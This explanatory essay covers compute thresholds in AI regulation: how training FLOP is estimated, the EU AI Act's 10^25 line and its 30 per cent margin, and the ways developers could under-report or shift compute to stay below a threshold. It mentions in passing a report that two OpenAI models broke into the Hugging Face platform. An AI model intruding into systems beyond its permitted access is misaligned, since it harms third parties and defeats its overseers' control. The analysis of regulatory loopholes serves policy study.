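# Compute thresholds in AI governance: measurement error, evasion and monitoring

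## How training compute is measured and how a rule on it can fail

A compute threshold is the amount of computation at which a legal duty, a review or a prohibition begins to apply to an AI model. The first one to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to the law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump has since revoked that order. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and laws in California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Under each of these rules, somebody, usually the developer, has to estimate how much computation a model used.

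Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. The law article compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's speed is then the speedometer reading. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training large models, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single H100 running at its peak would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Developers reach that total in months by running thousands of chips in parallel.

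### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is attractive as a basis for rules mainly because it correlates with a model's capability and risk. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Researchers have found that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls predictably as training compute increases, and they call these relationships scaling laws. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things and more people come to rely on it.

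A regulator can ask for a training run's compute before the model exists, because a developer about to spend millions on the run works out the figure beforehand. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also roughly check compute, since a cloud company can see how heavily a customer used its chips without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler add that costs rise with compute, which keeps universities and small firms out of scope, and that with the training method fixed, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model.

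Still, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. The correlation between compute and risk weakens with each of the three links that connect them (compute to loss, loss to capability, capability to risk). If, for illustration, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and tests of the model itself to determine what precautions the developer must take.

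A threshold that works this way is a trigger, which starts duties such as reporting or testing but forbids nothing. A cap is a threshold that nobody may exceed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, has drafted a model treaty with limits on FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a MIRI paper, says that a limit that is too low gives up a great deal of value, that one that is too high would be very dangerous, and that nobody knows how high is too high.

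A cap requires much more accurate measurement than a trigger. If a bad estimate puts a harmless model over a trigger, the developer writes a report and runs some tests, whereas the same mistake under a cap stops the project. An error in the other direction is worse still, because a dangerous model measured as below the cap may go ahead. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should carry less burdensome and less final requirements, which is a reason not to base caps on compute alone. But a cap has to apply before training, and the better measures mostly become available afterwards.

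### Two ways to get the number

The first method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the workload achieves. It never gets near 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. For language models it is usually 20 to 60 per cent, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

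A training run on 3,500 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, has a theoretical maximum of 2.72×10^25 FLOP over 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). At 40 per cent utilisation, the run uses 1.09×10^25 FLOP. Reducing utilisation by five percentage points lowers the total to 0.95×10^25 and puts the run below the EU threshold of 10^25, which it crosses at 36.7 per cent. Over the whole range from 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, the total varies from 0.54×10^25 to 1.63×10^25 FLOP.

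Peak speed is also easy to get wrong because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An 8-bit format typically doubles the speed of a 16-bit one, so putting the wrong format into the formula makes the total wrong by about a factor of two. For hardware that handles both at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smaller format, which errs towards overstating the total.

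The second method works from the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads. For each token, going forward through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or another four per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count.

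The short formula leaves out some work, chiefly the "attention" step, in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 from the short formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent. That gap is small enough for most purposes, but it can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the 3,500 chips had trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 0.96×10^25, below the 10^25 threshold, and a 6 per cent correction raises it to 1.02×10^25.

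The measured total also depends on what counts as an operation. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, counts that as two FLOP, but it notes that some measuring software counts it as one, which halves the total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of large AI developers, recommends leaving out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory, as well as versions of the model that the developer later discards. It would also accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. These conventions are sensible, but others are possible, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for choosing among them.

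### What an error does near the line

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods of estimating compute differ by at most a factor of two, even when the person estimating has to guess some of the inputs. A simple model of the error treats the estimate as the true compute multiplied by a random factor whose natural logarithm follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A typical error is then about 30 per cent upwards or 23 per cent downwards, close to the 30 per cent margin in the EU's guidelines. Two independent estimates would fall within a factor of two of each other about 94 per cent of the time, so 0.26 is at least plausible.

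A run that actually used 1.2×10^25 FLOP, 20 per cent above the threshold, will be measured as below it if the random factor is smaller than 1/1.2. The logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182, which is 0.70 standard deviations, and about 24 per cent of a bell curve lies more than that far below the mean. So honest error alone would put roughly one such run in four below the threshold.

If a developer makes three independent estimates and reports the lowest, the duty begins only when all three are above the line. The chance of that is 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76, or 44 per cent, so the run escapes the duty 56 per cent of the time. The developer has falsified nothing and could defend each estimate to an auditor. In practice the estimates would share some inputs, so their errors would be partly correlated and the real chance of escape would be between 24 and 56 per cent.

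Averaging the same three estimates (on the logarithmic scale) would cut the escape rate to about 11 per cent. So a rule that fixes the method in advance, or requires the developer to submit every estimate, makes better use of the same data than one that accepts any reasonable figure. Erben and colleagues go part of the way by proposing to calculate compute by both methods and take the harmonic mean, which leans towards the smaller number. This can matter near a threshold of 10^25, since estimates of 1.3×10^25 and 0.8×10^25 have an ordinary average of 1.05×10^25 but a harmonic mean of 0.99×10^25.

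The other obvious fix is to apply the duty at a lower level of measured compute. The table applies the same error model to a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which the rule should cover, and to one of 0.8×10^25 FLOP, which it should not.

| Reading at which the duty starts | 1.2×10^25 run escapes, one estimate | 1.2×10^25 run escapes, lowest of three | 0.8×10^25 run caught, one estimate | 0.8×10^25 run caught, lowest of three |
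|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00×10^25 | 24% | 56% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.78×10^25 | 5% | 14% | 54% | 16% |
| 0.69×10^25 | 2% | 5% | 72% | 37% |

To cut the escape rate to 5 per cent for developers who pick their figures, the rule has to start at 0.69×10^25. It then catches 72 per cent of the smaller runs whose developers honestly report a single estimate, but only 37 per cent of those whose developers pick the lowest of three. The buffer therefore affects honest developers more than the ones it was meant for.

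False alarms also take up regulators' time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and a lower threshold would cover more. False alarms may be acceptable when crossing the threshold triggers only light duties, but under a cap, each one makes somebody abandon a permitted project.

Measurement error matters mainly for runs close to the threshold. For runs at twice the threshold, a single estimate misses only about 0.4 per cent. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the exact method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Their argument is reasonable for developers whose runs quickly pass the threshold, but weaker for others because the rule gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

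### Goodhart's law in four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's set-up, a regulator has a goal it cannot observe, so it selects cases by whether a substitute measure passes a cut-off. A compute threshold fits this closely, with risk as the goal and FLOP as the substitute.

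Their simplest form, the *regressional* one, requires no bad behaviour. If the measure equals the goal plus noise, anyone who selects high readings also selects for noise. A regulator with the staff to examine ten models might pick the ten with the highest reported compute. Some will be there because their compute was overestimated, others because the developer wasted compute, and as a group they will be less capable than their figures suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as the easiest form to beat, by using Bayesian statistics to anticipate the noise and discount for it. I think both are right, because a discount corrects the average for the ten models but cannot show which of them were picked because of noise.

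The *extremal* form appears when selection moves cases out of the range in which people observed the relationship. Sometimes the formula was always too simple. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule works for Llama because most of its training texts were about 8,000 tokens long. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer, and Erben and colleagues warn that training mostly on texts above 100,000 tokens would need a more detailed formula. In other cases the underlying process changes. When Heim and Koessler wrote, developers usually spent about 1 per cent as much compute on refining a model as on its main training run, or "pre-training", so they recommended counting only pre-training. They knew that refinement could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would. A year later Erben and colleagues noted that one kind of refinement, reinforcement learning for reasoning, had taken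 a significant part of the Chinese company DeepSeek's compute, and that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

In the *causal* form, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. Compute and capability rise together partly because both depend on money, since a rich laboratory can buy more chips, hire better researchers and prepare better data. Suppose an authority caps every training run at 10^25 FLOP and all the leading laboratories train up to the cap. Their compute figures are then identical, so compute no longer gives a rough ranking of the laboratories, and the remaining differences between their models come from the researchers and the data. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest example is a teacher who changes the grades without teaching anything, though the comparison is imperfect because a compute cap also limits capability.

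In the last form, the *adversarial* one, somebody with different goals responds to the rule. Examples include reporting the lowest of three estimates and moving work into categories that the rule does not count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, among the uses of compute that existing measures miss. How a rule adds up compute can matter too. Erben and colleagues consider a model assembled from ten others that each took 10^25 FLOP. The sum is 10^26, but they recommend counting only the largest component, 10^25, because, they argue, combining models mostly reuses abilities those models already have. They concede that this could let a developer hide compute, but say they have seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

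How much harm follows depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong version, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap's distribution, and that the law is more likely to hold when extreme gaps are frequent.

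A dispute from late 2026 about a different measure shows what the strong version might look like. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to a Chinese press report on the exchange, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of capability (149 against 137). A cap on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that such a cap would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may produce worse-behaved models, though he calls his evidence for that preliminary.

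Compute has one advantage over pre-training loss as a measure to regulate, because a developer that uses less compute gives something up, unless it has a better method or an uncounted source of help. Customers do not pay for a low pre-training loss, so a developer can let it get worse while sacrificing almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example using perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and would still score infinitely badly.

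### One low reading, three explanations

Suppose a developer reports 0.95×10^25 FLOP for a model that performs as well as models far above the threshold. The developer may have estimated utilisation in good faith at 35 per cent when it was really 40 per cent. Such measurement errors can be reduced by using common counting rules, a fixed method and an average of several estimates.

A developer may also lower its reported figure deliberately, by choosing a favorable estimate or by training on the outputs of a larger model whose compute the rule ignores. It could also report nothing. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem from under-reporting, since a regulator cannot audit a figure that nobody has submitted. The regulator has to find such runs by looking for the chips.

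Third, a threshold can fail because developers find more efficient ways to train, even if the compute figure is correct and nobody has evaded the rule. More accurate measurement does not help, because the same amount of compute no longer indicates the same risk as when legislators chose the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train raises this problem for American law. The remedy is to move the threshold or add another measure.

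It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is avoiding a compute threshold or simply training efficiently, because distillation and synthetic data are ordinary engineering techniques that also lower the compute count. Larsen and colleagues face the same difficulty with loss, since a developer might change its training objective for good technical reasons and worsen its score as a result. A regulator who wants to punish evasion has to determine the developer's intent, but this isn't necessary just to identify which models need testing and test them.

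To catch wrong or dishonest figures, Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, and treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That tolerance looks generous, given that the same study says honest estimates differ by no more than a factor of two. The two estimates can also agree when the figures are false. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. When that utilisation is put into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. This is the same as the parameter estimate, so the two match whatever parameter and token counts the developer reported. The check therefore works only if some of the data comes from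 another source, such as a cloud provider's records or an electricity meter.

Independent measurement of that kind is possible but far from exact. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes a tool that estimates training compute from external signals such as a chip's power draw. Its median error was 10.4 per cent on ordinary workloads and about 25 per cent on workloads that its designer had built to mislead it. For the worst of these, the estimate was 41 per cent too low, enough to make a run of 1.69×10^25 FLOP appear to be just under 10^25.

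## The EU line at 10^25 operations and its 30 per cent error margin

The EU's AI Act classes the most powerful models that can do a wide range of tasks as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the EU market, called the provider, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

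The Act gives little detail on how to calculate the number of operations. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will follow them when enforcing the Act.

### Notification, and how the presumption can be corrected

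Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, or once the provider learns that it will. Providers allocate chips well ahead of time, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep tracking compute throughout training and the rest of the model's life. In a notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and describes how it reached that figure.

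Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission while it was drafting the guidelines, think a developer can be sure, about one to three weeks before pre-training begins, that it will cross the threshold. They warn that this may change if developers start to train their models continuously, because compute would then build up without a clear beginning, making it harder to say when a company should have known it would do so.

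A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can contest it when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark results, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exemption, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP has a better chance of being exempted than one at 10^26. It expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time.

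The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel also has the task of advising on classification, according to the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

When the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, the extra duties begin on the day it informs the provider. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can also fine the provider. A developer with an honest count of 0.95×10^25 therefore has no extra duties in practice until the Commission designates its model. At the time of the guidelines, compute was the only measure that required a model's original developer to notify the Commission, because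 the Commission had not yet adopted capability benchmarks for this purpose.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

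The Commission has few people for this work. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, says the Commission has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. It also quotes Brando Benifei, who was in charge of the Act in the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

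The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the 10^25 threshold appears to be unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, lists eleven changes and concludes that none rolled back anything already in force. The 10^25 presumption had been in force for almost a year by then. *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing, reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the EU's standards bodies for technical standards on general-purpose models. For now, providers have to rely on the guidelines' annex for how to count operations.

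The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. They wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought 10^25 would catch many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would be above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They also acknowledged that better training methods, which let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, are a reason to lower the threshold over time.

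### What providers have to count

Under recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, cumulative training compute includes the computation a developer uses in trying to make a model more capable before releasing it. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts.

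Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the public has no access to it, the provider counts the computation used to generate it, including the computation spent on discarded samples, because it had to generate all the samples to find the best ones. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and the provider keeps a tenth of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating all the tokens takes 1.6×10^24 FLOP, or 16 per cent of the threshold. Counting only the tokens that the provider kept would give 1.6 per cent.

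Reinforcement learning is similar, since the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the better ones. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99.8 per cent of the computation.

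Erben and colleagues would count AlphaGo Zero's search toward training compute, because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that program. But they would leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse. They compare it to any other dataset, and point out that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. The Commission had less freedom to leave it out because recital 111 names synthetic data generation. The Commission's rule is hard to apply to data that a developer buys, since the buyer may not know how large the seller's model was or how many samples the seller discarded.

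Providers also have to include the compute behind any existing models whose weights (their trained parameters) they merge or use as a starting point. This is stricter than the advice from Erben and colleagues, mentioned earlier, to count only the largest of several assembled models, which could hide compute. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP, makes three copies, spends another 2×10^24 on specialising each copy, and combines the three. Each copy accounts for 8×10^24 FLOP, so counting only the largest puts the combined model below the threshold. Counting the base once and adding all three specialisations gives 1.2×10^25, which is above it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest copy when the developer assembles the copies into a model that uses different parts for different inputs, and the fuller count when it averages their weights, so under their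 advice the choice of technique would decide whether this model crosses the threshold.

The cumulative count can also stop when a second company does some of the training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9×10^25 FLOP, and an unrelated company that knows this figure continues the training with another 0.29×10^25. The resulting model has used 1.19×10^25 FLOP, but neither company has to submit a notification, because the first is below 10^25 and the second is below a third of 0.9×10^25. A model can reach 1.33×10^25 FLOP in this way. The guidelines also have no rule for adding up successive modifications by different companies.

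The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still examine individual cases. If the second company works on behalf of the first, its compute counts as the first company's.

### What they may leave out

The annex also lists compute that providers need not count. Each exclusion has a practical reason, but it gives developers near the threshold an incentive to shift compute into the excluded categories. The table shows how this could work for an invented developer that sells a small "student" model trained partly on text generated by a larger "parent" model.

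| Work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student (100 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens) | 7.2 | Yes |
| Having the parent write 2 trillion tokens of private training text | 1.6 | Yes |
| Training the student on the best tenth of that text | 0.1 | Yes |
| Training the parent (400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 36.0 | No |
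| Abandoned experiments | 3.0 | No |
| Training a model that scores the student's answers | 0.3 | No |
| Safety and capability tests | 0.1 | No |

The developer has used 4.8×10^25 FLOP in total, but only 0.89×10^25 counts.

By far the largest exclusion in this example is the compute used to train the parent model for distillation. Excluding it encourages a developer to use most of its compute on a large parent and sell a student model that inherits many of the parent's abilities but takes much less compute to train.

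The exclusion covers training the parent but not running it. If the parent had processed all 12 trillion pre-training tokens to produce training targets for the student, it would have used 9.6×10^24 FLOP. That computation would most likely count under the general rule, raising the student's total from 0.89×10^25 to about 1.85×10^25. The parent's training also counts if the student starts from the parent's weights instead of learning only from its outputs.

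It is less clear what happens when a company distils its own model. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the original model's life, and lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next. If so, an in-house student model might share its parent's classification whatever its own operation count, and the exclusion would mainly help companies that distil somebody else's model. But the parent may not be covered if the company never sells access to it. The guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it provides to others, but they do not say whether training a student model counts.

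Providers do not have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. In the table, publishing the parent's 2 trillion tokens would lower the count from 0.89×10^25 to 0.73×10^25, but the developer's competitors could then use the data too. The annex does not define "publicly accessible", so it is unclear how easy the data must be to find or download.

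**Auxiliary models** help train the main model without becoming part of it. A reward model, for example, scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. Excluding their training from the compute count gives developers a reason to make them larger and rely on them more.

So far this kind of training has often used little compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Its training on comparisons between better and worse answers took about 5×10^20 FLOP, while training the original model took about 4×10^25. They would still count an auxiliary model's training if it and the main model improve each other as they train, whereas the annex always excludes it.

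The annex excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used to research more efficient training methods. Compute from years of research would be hard to divide among the models that benefited from it. But the exclusion also lets a developer near the threshold use unlimited compute to look for a better method, then train a more capable model with the same counted compute. The wording is also a poor fit for cases where software draws the lesson, as when an automated search chooses the training settings.

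The annex also excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data, which is in tension with the rule on discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and uses 10, it counts the compute used for all 100. If it generates ten batches of 10, uses one and calls the other nine failed experiments, it might count the compute for only 10. The annex does not define the difference between a failed experiment and a batch with many rejected samples.

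Providers do not count compute used for purely diagnostic work, such as capability tests and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). This exclusion is useful because a developer close to the line could otherwise stay below it by testing less.

Developers sometimes save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the work from about six operations per parameter and token to about eight. If a provider's chip logs show 1.2×10^25 FLOP in this case, it may subtract a quarter and report 0.9×10^25. The subtraction is legitimate, but anyone checking the logs needs to know about it.

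### Thirty per cent of the reported figure

A provider may estimate its compute by any method, provided that, in its "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. It must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The European Commission allows the margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training has finished.

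If a provider reports 9.9×10^24 FLOP, the true value could therefore be anywhere between 6.9×10^24 and 1.29×10^25. The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so the error as a share of the true value differs at each end of this range. A provider at the upper end has understated its compute by 23 per cent, while one at the lower end has overstated it by 43 per cent.

The presumption still depends on the actual amount of compute, so the 30 per cent margin does not raise the legal threshold to 1.3×10^25. But the margin makes it hard for the Commission to fault a provider that reported 9.9×10^24 in good faith and turned out to have used 1.25×10^25, because the estimate met the required accuracy and the provider did not know it had crossed the line. The Commission could still insist on notification once the true figure was known.

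The 30 per cent margin is large enough to cover the difference between the short and detailed formulas, which was about 6 per cent for Llama 3.1, but it may not cover a guess at utilisation. A provider that knows only that utilisation usually lies between 20 and 60 per cent, and assumes 40, could be wrong by half in either direction. Its estimate is within the margin only if true utilisation is between 28 and 52 per cent. The provider can avoid guessing, though, by measuring how fast its chips are working.

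Erben and colleagues compared the hardware and parameter methods on 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For a model trained with 1.05×10^25 operations, the two methods might give 0.85×10^25 and 1.19×10^25. Both estimates are within the 30 per cent margin, but only the higher one leads to a notification. The guidelines would allow the provider to use either method, and it has a reason to prefer whichever gives the lower estimate.

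Erben and colleagues propose averaging the two, which would remove this choice, but they are inconsistent about which average to use. In the main text they recommend the geometric mean, which here is 1.01×10^25, and in the annex the harmonic mean, which is 0.99×10^25. Because these fall on opposite sides of the threshold, a rule would have to specify the average as well as the methods.

Under the error model used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.26 on the logarithmic scale, about 76 per cent of honest estimates would fall within the margin, 16 per cent would be too low and 8 per cent too high. If that is roughly right, a strict accuracy requirement would put about one honest provider in four in breach, so it makes sense for the Commission to judge the care that went into an estimate. The weakness of this approach is that "best judgement" depends on what the provider believed. A company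 that made three estimates could report the lowest and document it thoroughly, and the annex does not explicitly require it to disclose the other two.

### Counting every operation equally

Under the guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision (the number of bits the chip uses for each number). Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule because a model trained in 32-bit format performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit format.

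The EU threshold tracks capability reasonably well, but it tracks cost less closely. A developer that switches from 16-bit to the faster 8-bit numbers can reach 10^25 FLOP in about half the time on the same chips, so two companies with identical chips and training times can report totals that differ by a factor of two. That difference is appropriate if the threshold is meant to indicate capability, since the company with the higher total has done about twice as much training.

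Counting every operation equally becomes difficult when a model replaces most of its multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit. From its energy use, they calculate that the factor of 6 in the short formula could fall to about 0.16. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 6×10^25 FLOP with the original factor and 1.6×10^24 with the adjusted one. The same run is therefore either six times the threshold or less than a fifth of it.

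The adjustment is hard to defend because it treats a saving in energy as a saving in operations. An operation that uses a thirty-eighth of the energy is still one operation, and Erben and colleagues themselves say that precision should not affect the count. The guidelines point towards the higher figure, but they refer only to "floating-point precision", and some of BitNet's operations may not be floating-point operations. If developers adopt such designs for their largest models, the Commission will have to decide which operations count towards the threshold.

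### Checking a declared total

A provider that estimates its model's training compute at below 10^25 operations has no duty to send the Commission that estimate. The figure normally goes into the technical documentation, which the Commission can ask to see. But the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation requirement, unless they are in the systemic-risk class. An open-source developer can therefore conclude from its own estimate that it doesn't have to write the documentation that would contain it. The Commission can still request the information from the developer.

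Erben and colleagues suggest that the first step in checking a figure is to compare the results of the hardware and parameter methods. The guidelines require only one of the two, so the Commission would have to ask for the other. The comparison is weak if both estimates rest on the same numbers from the provider.

Electricity use could supply a more independent number, since the technical documentation has to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. In the earlier example, 3,500 chips running for 90 days would use about 7.6 gigawatt-hours if each drew one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. If the provider declared only 2,500 chips, about 2.2 gigawatt-hours would be unexplained. The total is good for finding missing chips, but much less useful for showing whether their average utilisation was 35 or 40 per cent, a difference that can determine whether a run near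 the line crosses it. It also helps only if it comes from a meter or a bill, because a provider could calculate a false energy figure from a false chip count.

Cloud companies' records would also help, because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues doubt that the Commission could compel cloud companies to hand them over, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that providers could voluntarily share the records as proof of compliance. Such proof is less convincing when the provider and the cloud company belong to the same group. The study also mentions chips that log their own activity for inspectors, which would give stronger assurance, but the technology was not ready when the study was published.

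The Commission could also look more closely at any model that does unusually well on benchmarks for its declared compute. A high score does not prove that the provider under-reported, but the Commission can still designate the model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, and the provider takes on the same duties from then on. The Commission needs evidence of the true compute only to backdate those duties or to fine the provider for failing to notify.

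That evidence may have to come from an employee, because energy records and cloud bills cannot show that a provider made several estimates and withheld the higher ones. The Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and Erben and colleagues recommend setting up protected channels for them.

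## The US line at 10^26 operations and the frontier models trained below it

The US set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's and gave developers much less guidance on what to count. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the government. Until the Secretary did so, the duty covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and red-team test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

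Arithmetic on whole numbers counts toward the order's threshold because the order includes the words "integer or". The EU's guidelines leave this question open for designs such as BitNet. The order settled little else. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether developers had to include fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. They also found that no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP at the end of December 2024, three weeks before the order ended, while about 20 had passed the EU's 10^25. The general threshold therefore probably covered no developers for almost the whole time it applied.

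### How the states define the compute that counts

California's legislature first tried to regulate large models in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he doubted that cost and the number of operations were the right basis for regulation.

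A draft from May 2024 went further and included any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A later model that reached that performance with a tenth of the compute would still have been covered. But developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and the legislature dropped the wording.

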